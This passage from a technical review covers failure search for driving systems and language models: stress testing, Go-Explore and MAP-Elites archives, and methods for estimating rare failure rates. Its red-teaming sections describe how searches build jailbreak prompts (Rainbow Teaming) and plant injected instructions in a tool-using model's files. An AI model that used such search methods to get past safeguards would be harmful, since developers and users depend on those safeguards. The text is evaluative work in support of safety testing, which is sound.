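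Shorter time steps make random search weaker because independent accelerations cancel out more. If each acceleration comes from the same range, halving the step length over the same five seconds reduces the typical change in the pedestrian's speed by about 30%. Go-Explore can keep a useful series of accelerations and extend it, so it doesn't have to produce the whole series by chance in one attempt.

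Koren and Kochenderfer then used the backward algorithm to look for more likely versions of the failures each searcher had found. The algorithm trains a policy, here with PPO, from points progressively earlier in a known failure. It improved every failure. In the easy setting, the failures first found by PPO or tree search ended very near the optimum of 0, while those first found by Go-Explore improved greatly but remained worse than PPO's original result. In the medium setting, tree search followed by the backward algorithm gave the best result.

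As with the robot arm, PPO could improve a failure that another method had found, even though it could not find one itself. However, the backward algorithm ran for another 100 iterations with batches ten times as large, so some of its improvement may come from the extra simulation. Running the original searchers for longer would show how much.

The easy and medium settings also differ in both the heuristic and the pedestrian's starting position, so either change could have caused PPO's failure in the medium setting. Tree search and Go-Explore sampled actions uniformly, so they tried extreme actions from the start, whereas PPO sampled from its policy. Testing a purely random search would show how much uniform sampling helped in the medium setting. It can't fully explain the results in the hard setting, because tree search also sampled uniformly there and failed.

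PPO also had little time to learn. If the batch size counts simulation steps, 100 iterations amount to 50,000 steps, or only 1,000 full-length rollouts in the medium setting and 500 in the hard one. Go-Explore found collisions sooner, but PPO might have found them with more training or different settings.

### From a cheap simulator to an expensive one

Realistic driving simulators are slow, so every attempt is costly. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first searched a simpler simulator with PPO. They then used the backward algorithm to adapt the collision to a more detailed one. The table gives the number of detailed simulation steps before the first failure:

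| Difference between the simulators | PPO directly | Backward algorithm, new policy | Backward algorithm, policy from the simple simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of time steps | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| Numerical precision | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| Filtering of sensor readings | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| Full perception system | 135,000 | 6,330 | Not possible |

The method took fewer steps in the detailed simulator in every case, but it didn't always take fewer steps in total. For sensor filtering, it took 112,000 steps in the simple simulator alone, more than twice what PPO needed in the detailed one. For the full perception system, it took 106,330 steps across both simulators, fewer than PPO's 135,000. In most cases, the saving therefore depends on the simple simulator needing much less compute to run.

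Here PPO did find collisions by itself. The pedestrian started at the edge of the road, 1.9 metres from the centre of the car's lane, in the first three comparisons, and 2 metres back from the edge in the fourth. Both positions are closer than the 6 metres used in the earlier study's medium and hard settings. The two studies are therefore consistent if starting closer makes collisions much less rare.

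Reusing the policy from the simple simulator was fastest when it worked, but in some cases it found no failure, although a new policy did. Koren and colleagues suggest that the old policy's actions already varied too little for it to explore. This resembles entropy collapse in language models.

The team also found a collision in NVIDIA's DriveSim, an industrial simulator, after 4,060 steps and ten hours. The driver was still the simple traffic-following model, so this tested the search method in a realistic simulator but not on a realistic self-driving system.

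### A commercial truck

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the driving software of a commercial autonomous truck in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the searcher adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Errors drawn at random from the assumed distribution caused no collisions in 2,000 simulations. The Intelligent Driver Model crashed 40% of the time in the same test, so results on that model are a poor guide to how hard it is to find failures in a commercial system.

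AST caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 test simulations after training on 1,000. This is consistent with PPO's failure at the crosswalk, because AST's reward included the distance to the nearest vehicle. AST also used *soft actor-critic*, an algorithm that reuses stored experience and rewards randomness in the policy. It was still sensitive to the learning rate, with 96% of simulations in preliminary runs ending in a collision at 0.0003, compared with 3% at 0.001. One unsuccessful configuration is therefore weak evidence that a learning algorithm can't find a failure.

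Warner and colleagues compared AST with *diffusion-based failure sampling*, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of its own samples. The diffusion method caused collisions in only about 3% of 300 simulations, and AST's success rate was about 30 times higher. But AST's collisions mostly followed one pattern, while the diffusion method's were more varied and involved sensor errors that were much more likely to occur. A developer who compared only success rates would miss that the diffusion method gave a broader picture of what could go wrong.

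### Repeated and unavoidable crashes

Searching for a single most likely failure encourages repetition, whichever algorithm is used. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, used tree search to look for failures at a crosswalk with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25 failures it returned, a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had already stopped.

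After a reward was added for paths unlike those of earlier failures, the search returned 25 results. In four, the car came too close to a pedestrian, and in six, one car followed another too closely. The pedestrian was still at fault in the other 15. This reward helps find new types of failure only to the extent that their paths differ from those of the types already found.

Corso and colleagues redefined failure to exclude crashes that the car could not have prevented. A collision counted only if the car had broken a set of formal driving rules for more than a chosen share of the time. The searcher, which they trained with TRPO for this test, then found collisions in which the car had behaved improperly, whereas the car was not at fault in most of the collisions found under the original reward.

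More recent work treats unavoidable crashes as a problem for training as well as testing. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) warns that training a driving policy on situations with no safe response makes it worse in ordinary traffic. *SaFeR* (2026) generates only scenarios that a driver could in theory survive.

Counting failures can also exaggerate their variety. *Dynasto* (2026), which combines reinforcement learning with a search over starting conditions, found roughly 200 distinct failures in each system it tested, but clustering reduced them to about 12 patterns. Adding the search revealed about 22% more patterns than reinforcement learning alone. An archive can separate different kinds of scenario from the start by grouping them by features. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) builds such an archive for robots that work with people, using features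 such as how strongly the robot's estimate favored the wrong goal.

### Shorter searches

Other recent methods have the searcher make larger changes to a scenario, rather than build a crash one small disturbance at a time. In Ransiek, Plaum and colleagues' *GOOSE* (2024), each action revises another vehicle's entire path, and the simulator then runs the whole scenario. The reward is still sparse (−1 until the scenario meets the chosen conditions, 0 when it does), but the searcher makes fewer decisions before getting a result.

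*Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose the starting scene and scores how dangerous the resulting traffic becomes. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) starts from a snapshot of a collision and works backwards to the traffic that could have led to it. This removes the need to find a first collision by trial and error, but someone must know in advance what a collision looks like.

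### Applying the method to other systems

AST needs very little access to the system under test. Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state they could not read. They controlled the simulator's random-number seeds, which determine all its chance events, and could return to any earlier point by replaying the same seeds. An archive can work with any system that allows exact replay, even one that can't save its state. Replay becomes unreliable if the system contains randomness that the searcher can't control, or if the owner changes the system during the search.

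The probability model is harder to carry over. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) states that AST needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario. Warner and colleagues assumed a distribution for the truck's sensor errors, meant to represent the worst performance a safety specification would allow, rather than measuring the real errors. They can therefore call a failure likely or unlikely only under that assumption.

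For some systems, even a reasonable assumption about probabilities is hard to make. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, tested a car surrounded by eight others, each of which could change lanes in either direction, accelerate, brake or carry on. These five options per car give 390,625 combinations at every step, and drivers' choices depend on one another. Du and Driggs-Campbell replaced the probabilities with a classifier trained on people's judgements of which situations looked dangerous. In one configuration, the median share of unsafe moments in the failures rose from 21% to 32%, but the method no longer searched for the most likely failure.

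The same difficulty arises with language models. A second model can estimate how natural a prompt sounds, but this estimate isn't the probability that a user will send it, and an attacker chooses prompts deliberately.

A simulator can detect a collision by checking distances, but detecting many language model failures requires judging meaning, and a search algorithm may learn to fool the judge.

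## Archives of states and prompts for language models

The need to judge meaning also makes it hard to build an archive for a language model. Go-Explore repeatedly chooses a stored state, returns to it and explores from there, so it needs a way to return to states and a way to tell which states are alike. With text, returning to a state is usually the easier of the two.

### Returning to a piece of text

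When a model generates an answer without using tools, its state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. To return to token 500, a program feeds the model the prompt and the first 500 tokens of the answer, then lets it continue. This restores the state exactly, and the model processes existing tokens much faster than it generates new ones.

An agent's state also includes everything its tools can change, such as files and inboxes. A test environment can save a copy of these along with the transcript. Without a saved copy, the search has to repeat the earlier actions to return to a state, and the target may respond differently because it samples its replies. If each of six turns has a 90% chance of repeating, a replay reaches the stored state only 53% of the time. Live tools make replay even less reliable because web pages change and sent emails can't be undone.

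A tester who controls the target's whole context can insert the recorded replies instead of sampling them again. A tester outside a finished product can often only send new messages, so the search needs a rule for when to stop trying to return to a stored state. When Ecoffet and colleagues trained a policy to return to stored cells in Atari games, they ended any attempt that had not reached its goal 1,000 steps after the policy began to act more randomly.

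### Deciding which texts are alike

Shrinking an image removes small differences and keeps large ones. Text has no equally simple equivalent, because one added word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and two sentences with the same meaning may share no words. To group similar texts, designers have tried fixed categories, distances between embeddings, and the judgement of another language model.

*DéjàQ* (2026), which evolves training questions for a language model, sorts its archive into fixed categories. The archive is easy to read, but it can't separate kinds of text that nobody thought to list.

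With embeddings, the designer has to decide how far apart two texts must be to count as different. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) notes that this threshold is hard to set when the embedding has many dimensions. Its archive instead has a fixed number of cells, each with a centre. If a new behaviour is farther from every centre than the two closest centres are from each other, it replaces one of those two as a centre. The cells therefore spread out as the search finds more varied behaviour.

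A language model can compare meanings directly, but it may accept too many candidates as new. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which searches for varied recommendations, a model decides whether each candidate is new. The archive grew throughout the search, but the average distance between its entries changed little after about the first 100 evaluations. According to the paper, this is probably because the model compares each candidate only with its nearest neighbours, so new entries fill in a region that the archive already spans. The number of entries can therefore overstate how widely a search has explored.

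### A language model that chooses where to return

*Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) uses a language model to make all the choices that Go-Explore's designers had made by hand. GPT-4 reads a numbered list of stored states and picks the most promising one. The search restores that state in the simulator, and GPT-4 is given a list of the actions it has already tried and chooses a few to try from there. GPT-4 then decides which of the new states are interesting enough to keep.

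Lu and colleagues tested the method on puzzles and text games, including the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They also replaced each of GPT-4's choices with a simple rule: choosing states at random, choosing actions at random, or keeping everything in the archive.

| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI (moving objects in a grid) | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 84% | 92% |
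| Random choice of state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Archive keeps everything | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| No list of tried actions | 33% | 72% | 72% |
| Classic Go-Explore | 38% | 4% | 0% |

Random actions lowered performance the most in the two longer tasks, although Go-Explore had relied on them in Atari games. Classic Go-Explore had only 150 steps in the Game of 24 and 250 in BabyAI, compared with millions or billions in its original experiments. The results therefore show that GPT-4's suggestions save many steps, but they don't rule out random actions succeeding with more steps. The smaller differences in the last two columns are also uncertain, because those columns have only 25 runs per version.

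Intelligent Go-Explore needed only 250 steps per BabyAI task, whereas GLAM, an earlier method that trained a language model with reinforcement learning, used 1.5 million steps and did much worse. ReAct, which prompts GPT-4 to reason before each action and keeps no archive, also beat GLAM by a wide margin, so beating GLAM did not require an archive. The archive's benefit is clearer in Coin Collector, a maze game in which Intelligent Go-Explore found the coin and every other method failed.

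The method depends on the model's ability to recognise progress. GPT-4 can identify 6 and 4 as a promising pair because their product is 24. It would have much less evidence for ranking twenty refusals by how close the target came to complying.

### Restarts, memory and exploration in GRPO training

Lu and colleagues did not update the model's weights. Three later methods apply related ideas in GRPO training, but none keeps a full archive of states.

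Zheng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore*, restart a model partway through its own solutions to mathematics problems. The model writes a complete solution, and the method finds the tokens where its entropy was highest. It then samples several new continuations from each of those points. The share that reach the right answer gives an estimate V of how promising each point is, and the method multiplies the advantages of the continuations by

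e^(V_previous − V_current)

where V_previous is the estimate for the preceding restart point. If V rises from 0.25 to 0.75 between two points, the factor is 0.61, and if it falls by the same amount, the factor is 1.65. Updates are therefore smaller where the solution is already going well.

Restarting can make many more groups informative. If a policy is right half the time at each step of the ten-step lock, a group of 16 rollouts from the beginning is informative only 1.6% of the time. After six correct steps, this rises to 64%. But the policy first has to make those six correct steps, and the method needs a way to identify them as correct. Zheng and colleagues restart from correctly completed solutions and discard any prompt on which every rollout fails, so their method doesn't help when the policy starts with no successes.

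Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization*, give the agent a memory instead. Their method, EMPO², addresses a failure they saw in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. An agent trained with GRPO had to turn on a red light bulb in another room. It kept trying to use the bulb from the room it was in and did not go looking for it.

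With EMPO², the agent writes a short tip after each attempt, for example that a circuit still isn't connected to its battery. On later attempts, it sometimes receives up to ten tips relevant to its situation. Some updates then train the model to repeat the successful actions without the tips in its prompt. The method also adds a novelty reward of 1/n, where n is the number of similar states already seen.

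A tip preserves information that the reward discards, such as where an earlier attempt ended. Unlike an archive, it doesn't return the agent to that point, so the agent has to repeat the route and may go wrong on the way. But the method can run on a system that can't be reset.

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, train the agent to explore as a separate task. They list checkpoints in each environment, such as rooms, objects and things the agent can do with them. In exploration rollouts the agent has no goal, and its reward is the share of checkpoints it discovers. GRPO training alternates these with ordinary task rollouts, at five task rollouts per exploration rollout.

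Ordinary GRPO training made agents worse at exploring. Ye and colleagues gave each agent up to 100 steps to explore three text environments without a task. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% of the checkpoints in the environments before training and 18.8% after GRPO training on tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share fell from 22.2% to 12.6%. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that they did not train, found 89.5%.

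The table compares each method with its GRPO baseline. None of the trained models uses a memory or a separate exploration phase during these tests.

| Change to GRPO | Test | GRPO | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts at uncertain tokens | Eight mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.3% | 57.3% |
| Restarts at uncertain tokens | The same, Qwen2.5-32B | 62.5% | 65.6% |
| EMPO² | ScienceWorld, score from −100 to 100 | 33.2 | 75.9 |
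| EMPO² | WebShop, a simulated online shop | 66.1% | 76.9% |
| Exploration rollouts | Three text environments, Qwen2.5-7B | 68.4% | 70.9% |
| Exploration rollouts | The same, Qwen3-4B | 73.9% | 77.2% |

EMPO²'s gain on ScienceWorld is the largest, but the 128.6% improvement that Liu and colleagues report overstates it. They divide EMPO²'s gain over GRPO by GRPO's score of 33.2, on a scale where the untrained model scored −61.3. Relative to the untrained model, GRPO gained 94.5 points and EMPO² gained 137.2, or 45% more. On WebShop, GiGPO, the GRPO variant with per-step advantages, succeeded in 75.2% of cases without memory, and EMPO²'s lead over it is well within the reported uncertainty.

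The gains from restarts are smaller, at about three points, and Zheng and colleagues did not match computation between the two methods. They argue that they couldn't, because a restart generates only part of a solution, but they could reasonably have given both methods the same number of generated tokens.

The most relevant result for an attacker that never succeeds is that Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 24.9% to 39.0% when Ye and colleagues trained it only on exploration rollouts, which reward finding checkpoints but not completing tasks. Checkpoint rewards differ between rollouts even when every rollout would fail the task, so GRPO can still learn from them. However, someone has to write the list of checkpoints. This is feasible for a simulated kitchen, but a red team doesn't know in advance which states lead to an undiscovered failure.

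### Archives of prompts

An archive can also store whole prompts instead of intermediate points on the way to an answer. Most such methods use MAP-Elites (Mouret and Clune, 2015), from which Go-Explore took its rule for updating cells. The designer supplies a way to score solutions and a set of features that assign each solution to a cell. The search picks a stored solution, alters it, scores the result and works out its cell. It stores the new solution if that cell is empty or holds a solution with a lower score, so the archive keeps the best solution found so far for each combination of features. The search doesn't have to return to a stored state before exploring further, because it can edit a stored prompt directly.

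*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) applied this method to red teaming. Its grid has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. At each step, the search picks a stored prompt and a different cell, preferring cells where attacks have been weak. One language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, the target model answers it, and another model judges whether the answer is less safe than the answer to the cell's current prompt. If it is, the new prompt replaces the current one.

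After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked against two less guarded models. All four models are now old. These percentages describe the final archive, and the success rate per attempt could be much lower. Each cell received 20 candidates on average, so if each candidate had an independent 12% chance of success and the judge always kept a successful one, about 92% of cells would end up with a working attack.

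Reusing stored prompts helped. Samvelyan and colleagues tested this in a search for trivia questions that the target gets wrong. The full search filled 97% of cells with an average score of 0.91, while a version that wrote every question from scratch filled 90% with an average of 0.79. In the safety tests, the full search also beat a version that could alter a prompt only within its own cell, so an attack developed for one category can be a useful starting point for another.

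Prompts with different labels could still be similar attacks. The search normally rejects a rewritten prompt that is too similar to its parent. Removing this filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised the prompts' average overlap in wording from 0.42 to 0.79, where 1 means identical, because the search copied a few effective prompts into many cells.

The results also depend heavily on which classifier judges success. Samvelyan and colleagues used Rainbow Teaming to generate 1,000 prompts for 100 specific harmful behaviours from a public benchmark. One classifier counted eight successes and another counted 66. For PAIR, which used the same model to write its attacks, the same classifiers counted one and 14 successes from 2,000 prompts. Rainbow Teaming did better by either count, but the study didn't include an attacker trained with reinforcement learning, so it doesn't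 establish whether an archive works better than PPO or GRPO.

A model retrained to refuse known attacks can still be vulnerable to new ones, so developers should search again after retraining. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse prompts from 12 archives and tested it on prompts from three others. The success rate of the test prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the retrained model still filled 39% of the archive with working attacks.

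Later methods kept the archive but changed what it stores or how it defines a cell. Ruby Teaming adds a memory to the search. *RainbowPlus* (2025) and *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) are also successors. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels each cell by an attack's strategy and encoding, to help defenders sort what the search finds. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) drops the grid and groups prompts by how compatible their texts are. This avoids fixing the categories in advance, but two wordings of the same attack could fall into different groups.

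The best-controlled test of a prompt-style archive uses ordinary problem solving. *EliteReplay* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to collect varied correct solutions, which are then shown to a model again during reinforcement learning. It compares this archive with one built by independent sampling, where each archive used 72,000 attempts and supplied 1,500 solutions. Among questions with at least two solutions in both archives, randomly chosen pairs of solutions used different strategies 66.2% of the time with MAP-Elites and 45.5% with independent sampling. Since the number of attempts was equal, the extra variety came from the search method. However, correct solutions were common from the start, so the comparison provides little evidence about finding a first success.

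### Go-Explore against a tool-using model

Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, adapted Go-Explore to look for failures in GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024. The model had tools for files, shell commands, email and the web, and some of the files contained planted instructions. The search restored saved snapshots and tried altered actions from them. The study reports 28 runs lasting between 20 and 180 seconds.

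The target uses no tools when it refuses, so an archive cell that records only tool use does not distinguish one refusal from another. Bhatt and colleagues report that 96% of attack intents fell into a single cell. In Pitfall, different rooms shared a cell because their images happened to look alike. Here, the refusals look alike because safety training teaches the target to respond to very different requests in the same way.

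The remedy was a fuller *signature*, the description that determines the cell. It adds the tools' inputs and outputs and the last three user messages to the tools' names. This separates the refusals by recording what the attacker asked for, so two different refused requests count as different states even if the target was no closer to failing in either.

Bhatt and colleagues ran both signatures with five random seeds, which set the search's chance decisions. They counted *findings*, meaning alerts from an automatic detector:

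| Seed | Tool names only | Full signature |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean | 1.8 | 4.6 |

The whole difference between the means comes from seed 42. Without it, both signatures average exactly 1.75 findings. If the spread in these runs is typical, a researcher would need roughly 40 seeds per signature to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of 2.8.

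Bhatt and colleagues rightly conclude that a single seed is unreliable. However, the eightfold spread they attribute to seeds is the ratio between the two signatures on seed 42 (16 to 2), so it doesn't measure variation between seeds. Repeating a seed may not even reproduce a run, because the target samples its own replies.

Most of the study's other conclusions rest on that same seed, which 20 of the 28 runs use. One is that rewarding the search for signs of a real attack causes a "94% exploration collapse". This figure is the drop in findings, from 16 to 1, between two runs with the full signature. The 16 is the outlier in the table, and the other four seeds produced between 0 and 4 findings without the reward, so a result of 1 is unremarkable. Tool calls also fell, from 84 to 7, which is some evidence of reduced exploration. But in another comparison, findings rose from 2 to 18 with the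 reward. None of these four runs produced a verified failure, so the study doesn't establish that the reward helps or that it consistently harms.

A finding counts as a *verified failure* only if untrusted content contained an injected instruction, a dangerous action followed immediately, and the action succeeded. Bhatt and colleagues estimate that 70% to 90% of findings are false alerts. Their results table supports this estimate, since in the runs that list both findings and verified failures, 17 of 123 findings passed the check and 86% did not. The study's headline total of 13 verified failures omits four that appear in the same table.

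Six of the 13 came from a single run with the tool-names signature, and the study attributes them to that signature's simplicity. But that run lasted 150 seconds and had a prompt-injection filter, while the runs with the full signature lasted 90 seconds and had no filter. It also made 411 tool calls, several times as many as the full-signature runs. The extra time, the filter or chance could explain the result equally well.

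Bhatt and colleagues also conclude that their three improvements (the fuller signature, the extra reward and prompts aimed at particular tools) interfere with each other, because a run that combined them found nothing. But that run made no tool calls, so it may have failed to start properly, as they acknowledge. An "enhanced" agent, which they describe as using full optimisation, produced 26 findings and five verified failures in 180 seconds. If it used the same three improvements, the two results are hard to reconcile.

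In a separate experiment without the filter, they ran up to 100 independent searches of 60 seconds each. Twenty searches found four types of failure. Running 100 increased the number of attacks to 54 but added no new types. Searches that don't share their archives can rediscover the same weaknesses many times.

The study does not compare its search with a PPO or GRPO attacker, or with the same search without an archive. Its figures for manual red teaming and random testing are typical values from the literature, not results from the same environment. It shows that a Go-Explore search can find real failures in a tool-using model, but not that the search succeeded because of the archive or that training an attacker would have found fewer failures.

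### What carries over from games

An archive helps most when success takes several steps and the search can recognise each one. Suppose an attack works only if three turns all succeed, and each succeeds once in 100 attempts. An attacker who starts from the beginning every time succeeds once in a million attempts. A search that saves its progress after each successful turn needs about 300 tries. But if the intermediate states all look like ordinary refusals, the search cannot identify which ones to save, and the success rate falls back to one in a million.

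The results from games carry over best to agents in a resettable test environment, where files and tool calls leave visible signs of progress. They carry over poorly to an attack made up of one prompt and one reply, because there is no intermediate state to return to. Reusing archived prompts can still help with such an attack, but only if they worked against another target or came measurably closer to working.

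With language, the exploration step also needs a language model to propose actions, because random words rarely form a useful message, whereas random button presses often move a game character somewhere new. An archive can return the model to the right situation, so that it has to find only the next step instead of a whole attack, but this can't help much if the model almost never proposes that step.

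No study covered here compares these methods directly with PPO or GRPO on a defended language model. A fair test would give every method the same attacker model, the same fixed version of the target, and equal limits on target queries and generated tokens. It would compare standard GRPO, GRPO with PISmith's changes, an archive search without training, and independent sampling from the untrained attacker. It could also include GRPO with rollouts that start from archived states, to test whether the robot-arm result holds for language models. In that experiment, PPO learned the task once it could start partway through a successful route.

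The targets should range from one that the untrained attacker sometimes beats to one that it never beats in thousands of attempts. Each method would need dozens of seeds if results vary as much as they did for Bhatt and colleagues. The main measurements would be the number of queries before the first verified failure and the number of distinct weaknesses found. Weaknesses would be counted using categories that no method had used as a reward or an archive cell. GRPO should do well where early successes are common and one trained attacker can serve many test cases. The archive is most likely to do well on long tasks with visible progress, where GRPO would receive almost only zero rewards.

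## From a found failure to a failure rate in deployment

A search that breaks a target shows that the target can fail, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. PISmith's 87% success rate applies to an attacker that had used 15,000 queries to learn what works. Ordinary users write very different prompts, and few of them are trying to make the target fail.

Go-Explore's archive alone can't give a failure rate, because it doesn't record how often each route would occur by chance. Adaptive stress testing accounts for probability, but it looks for the single most likely crash, whereas the failure rate is the total probability of all sequences that end in a crash.

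*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that optimising for failures can mislead, because it can find failures too rare to ever come up in practice and can miss others by searching in the wrong place.

We can also know how often something happens without finding an example. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. No known method can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code. But the codes behave like random numbers, so a random input has about a 1 in 2^256 chance of producing it.

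### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model fails on one query in a million. At 100 million queries a day, it fails about 100 times a day. A developer who tests 10,000 of the same kind of query has only a 1% chance of seeing a failure:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

A test without failures still sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If none of n independent tests fails, the 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

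(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, if n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 30,000 failures a day at 100 million queries. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 3 million clean tests. The bound applies only to the kind of query tested, so a clean result on ordinary prompts doesn't bound the failure rate under deliberate attacks.

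Testing each prompt once can miss failures that appear when the same prompt is sampled many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 plainly harmful requests, sampling 10,000 answers to each request from each model. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next token, each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

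With this many samples, even rare errors by the judge matter. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of requests that the model always handles safely will appear to have at least one harmful answer. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that this judge is more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but false alarms could still explain part of each increase.

### Reweighting a biased sample

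*Importance sampling* measures a rare event by making it common and then correcting for the change. If p(x) is the probability of x in ordinary use and q(x) its probability under the biased sampler, then

failure rate = average over samples from q of [ h(x) · p(x) / q(x) ]

where h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure that the biased sampler produces 1,000 times too often counts as a thousandth of a failure.

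Angell and colleagues applied this to a model's answers. They built the biased sampler by adding a vector to the target's internal activations to push it towards harmful answers. The estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. However, each estimate covers a single request, and harmless rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

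Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if the ratio p(x)/q(x) is available, where p(x) is the probability that a user would send the exact prompt x and q(x) is the probability that the method would generate it. For a trained attacker, q(x) comes from the attacker's token probabilities, but p(x) is still missing.

Even if p(x) were available, an attacker that had settled on one kind of success would be a poor sampler. In the earlier example of a target with two weaknesses, the fully trained attacker uses weakness A in 99.9% of attempts and weakness B in 0.003%. Suppose users trigger each weakness once in a million queries, so the true failure rate is two in a million. In 97% of batches of 1,000 attacks, B never appears and the estimate is one in a million. In nearly all the others, B appears once, is weighted as a thirtieth of a failure and raises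 the estimate to about 34 in a million. The estimates average out to the true rate, but almost every one is wrong. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage.

### An archive that keeps count

*Multilevel splitting* resembles an archive search that also keeps track of probabilities. It needs a score for how close an attempt has come to failure and a series of rising score levels, the last of which is the failure itself. The failure probability is then a product:

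P(failure) = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2, given level 1) × …

On the ten-step lock, the score is the number of correct choices so far. The search starts 1,000 random attempts, and about 250 get the first choice right. It discards the rest, copies survivors at random until there are 1,000 again, and continues each one to the second choice. After ten rounds, it multiplies the ten survival rates, each close to 1/4, to estimate the one-in-a-million chance of opening the lock.

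For K levels, each with probability r and N independent samples, the relative error is approximately

√( K · (1 − r) / (r · N) )

Six levels with a probability of 0.1 each give an overall probability of one in a million. With 1,000 samples per level, or 6,000 in total, the relative error is about 23%. Plain sampling needs about 18.5 million samples for the same accuracy.

How much splitting saves depends above all on the score. When all refusals score the same, splitting has no intermediate levels and is no better than plain sampling. A misleading score is worse, because if most failures come from attempts that score badly early on, splitting usually discards those attempts and underestimates the failure rate.

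The formula also assumes that samples at each level are independent. Copies of the same sample share a history, so the real error is larger than the formula gives when a few early survivors produce most of the later samples. For the estimate to apply to deployment, random events must occur as often in the simulation as they would in use. In the crosswalk study, Go-Explore drew pedestrian movements uniformly from the permitted range, so counting its surviving attempts would have measured how often a car hits pedestrians who move that way, rather than real pedestrians.

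### Splitting partial answers

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted a form of splitting to text. Their method generates many answers in parallel, each with an equal share of the total probability at first. At regular intervals, it sorts the partial answers into groups and gives each group roughly the same number of copies. For example, if 10 of 1,000 partial answers look likely to become failures, it might replace those 10 with 500 copies in total, which together still carry 1% of the probability, and reduce the other 990 to 500, which carry the remaining 99%. The estimated failure rate is the total probability carried by the answers that turn out to be failures.

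Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average for any grouping of the answers, but poor grouping makes individual runs unreliable. They tested several kinds of grouping on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic continuation of one prompt about 1.24 times in 100,000. An efficiency of 2 means plain sampling would need twice as many samples for the same accuracy.

| Basis for grouping partial stories | Final stories that were toxic | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
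|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of the text so far | 97.3% | 0.38 |
| The model's activations at first, then toxicity | 76.7% | 2.16 |
| Random | 0.1% | 0.18 |

The version that found the most toxic stories measured their frequency less accurately than plain sampling did. Many stories start harmlessly and turn toxic later, so the toxicity of a short opening poorly predicts how the story will end. The model's internal activations predicted toxicity earlier, but outside testers of commercial models usually can't access them.

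Even the more efficient version was imprecise. With 14,336 samples per run, its estimates had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, which is larger than the probability it was measuring. The reference value for that probability came from about a million plain samples, which would contain only 13 toxic stories at that rate, so the reference itself has an error of about 28%. Liu and colleagues rank methods by how far their average estimates fall from this reference, but differences of a few percent mean little.

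The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. On another prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling and reused the same stories. At the lowest threshold, two importance-sampling methods, including the one from Angell and colleagues, were off from the new reference by about 60%. The weighted-ensemble versions came within 15% because they had kept sampling stories that did not count as toxic under the original definition.

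### Estimating rare outputs across many prompts

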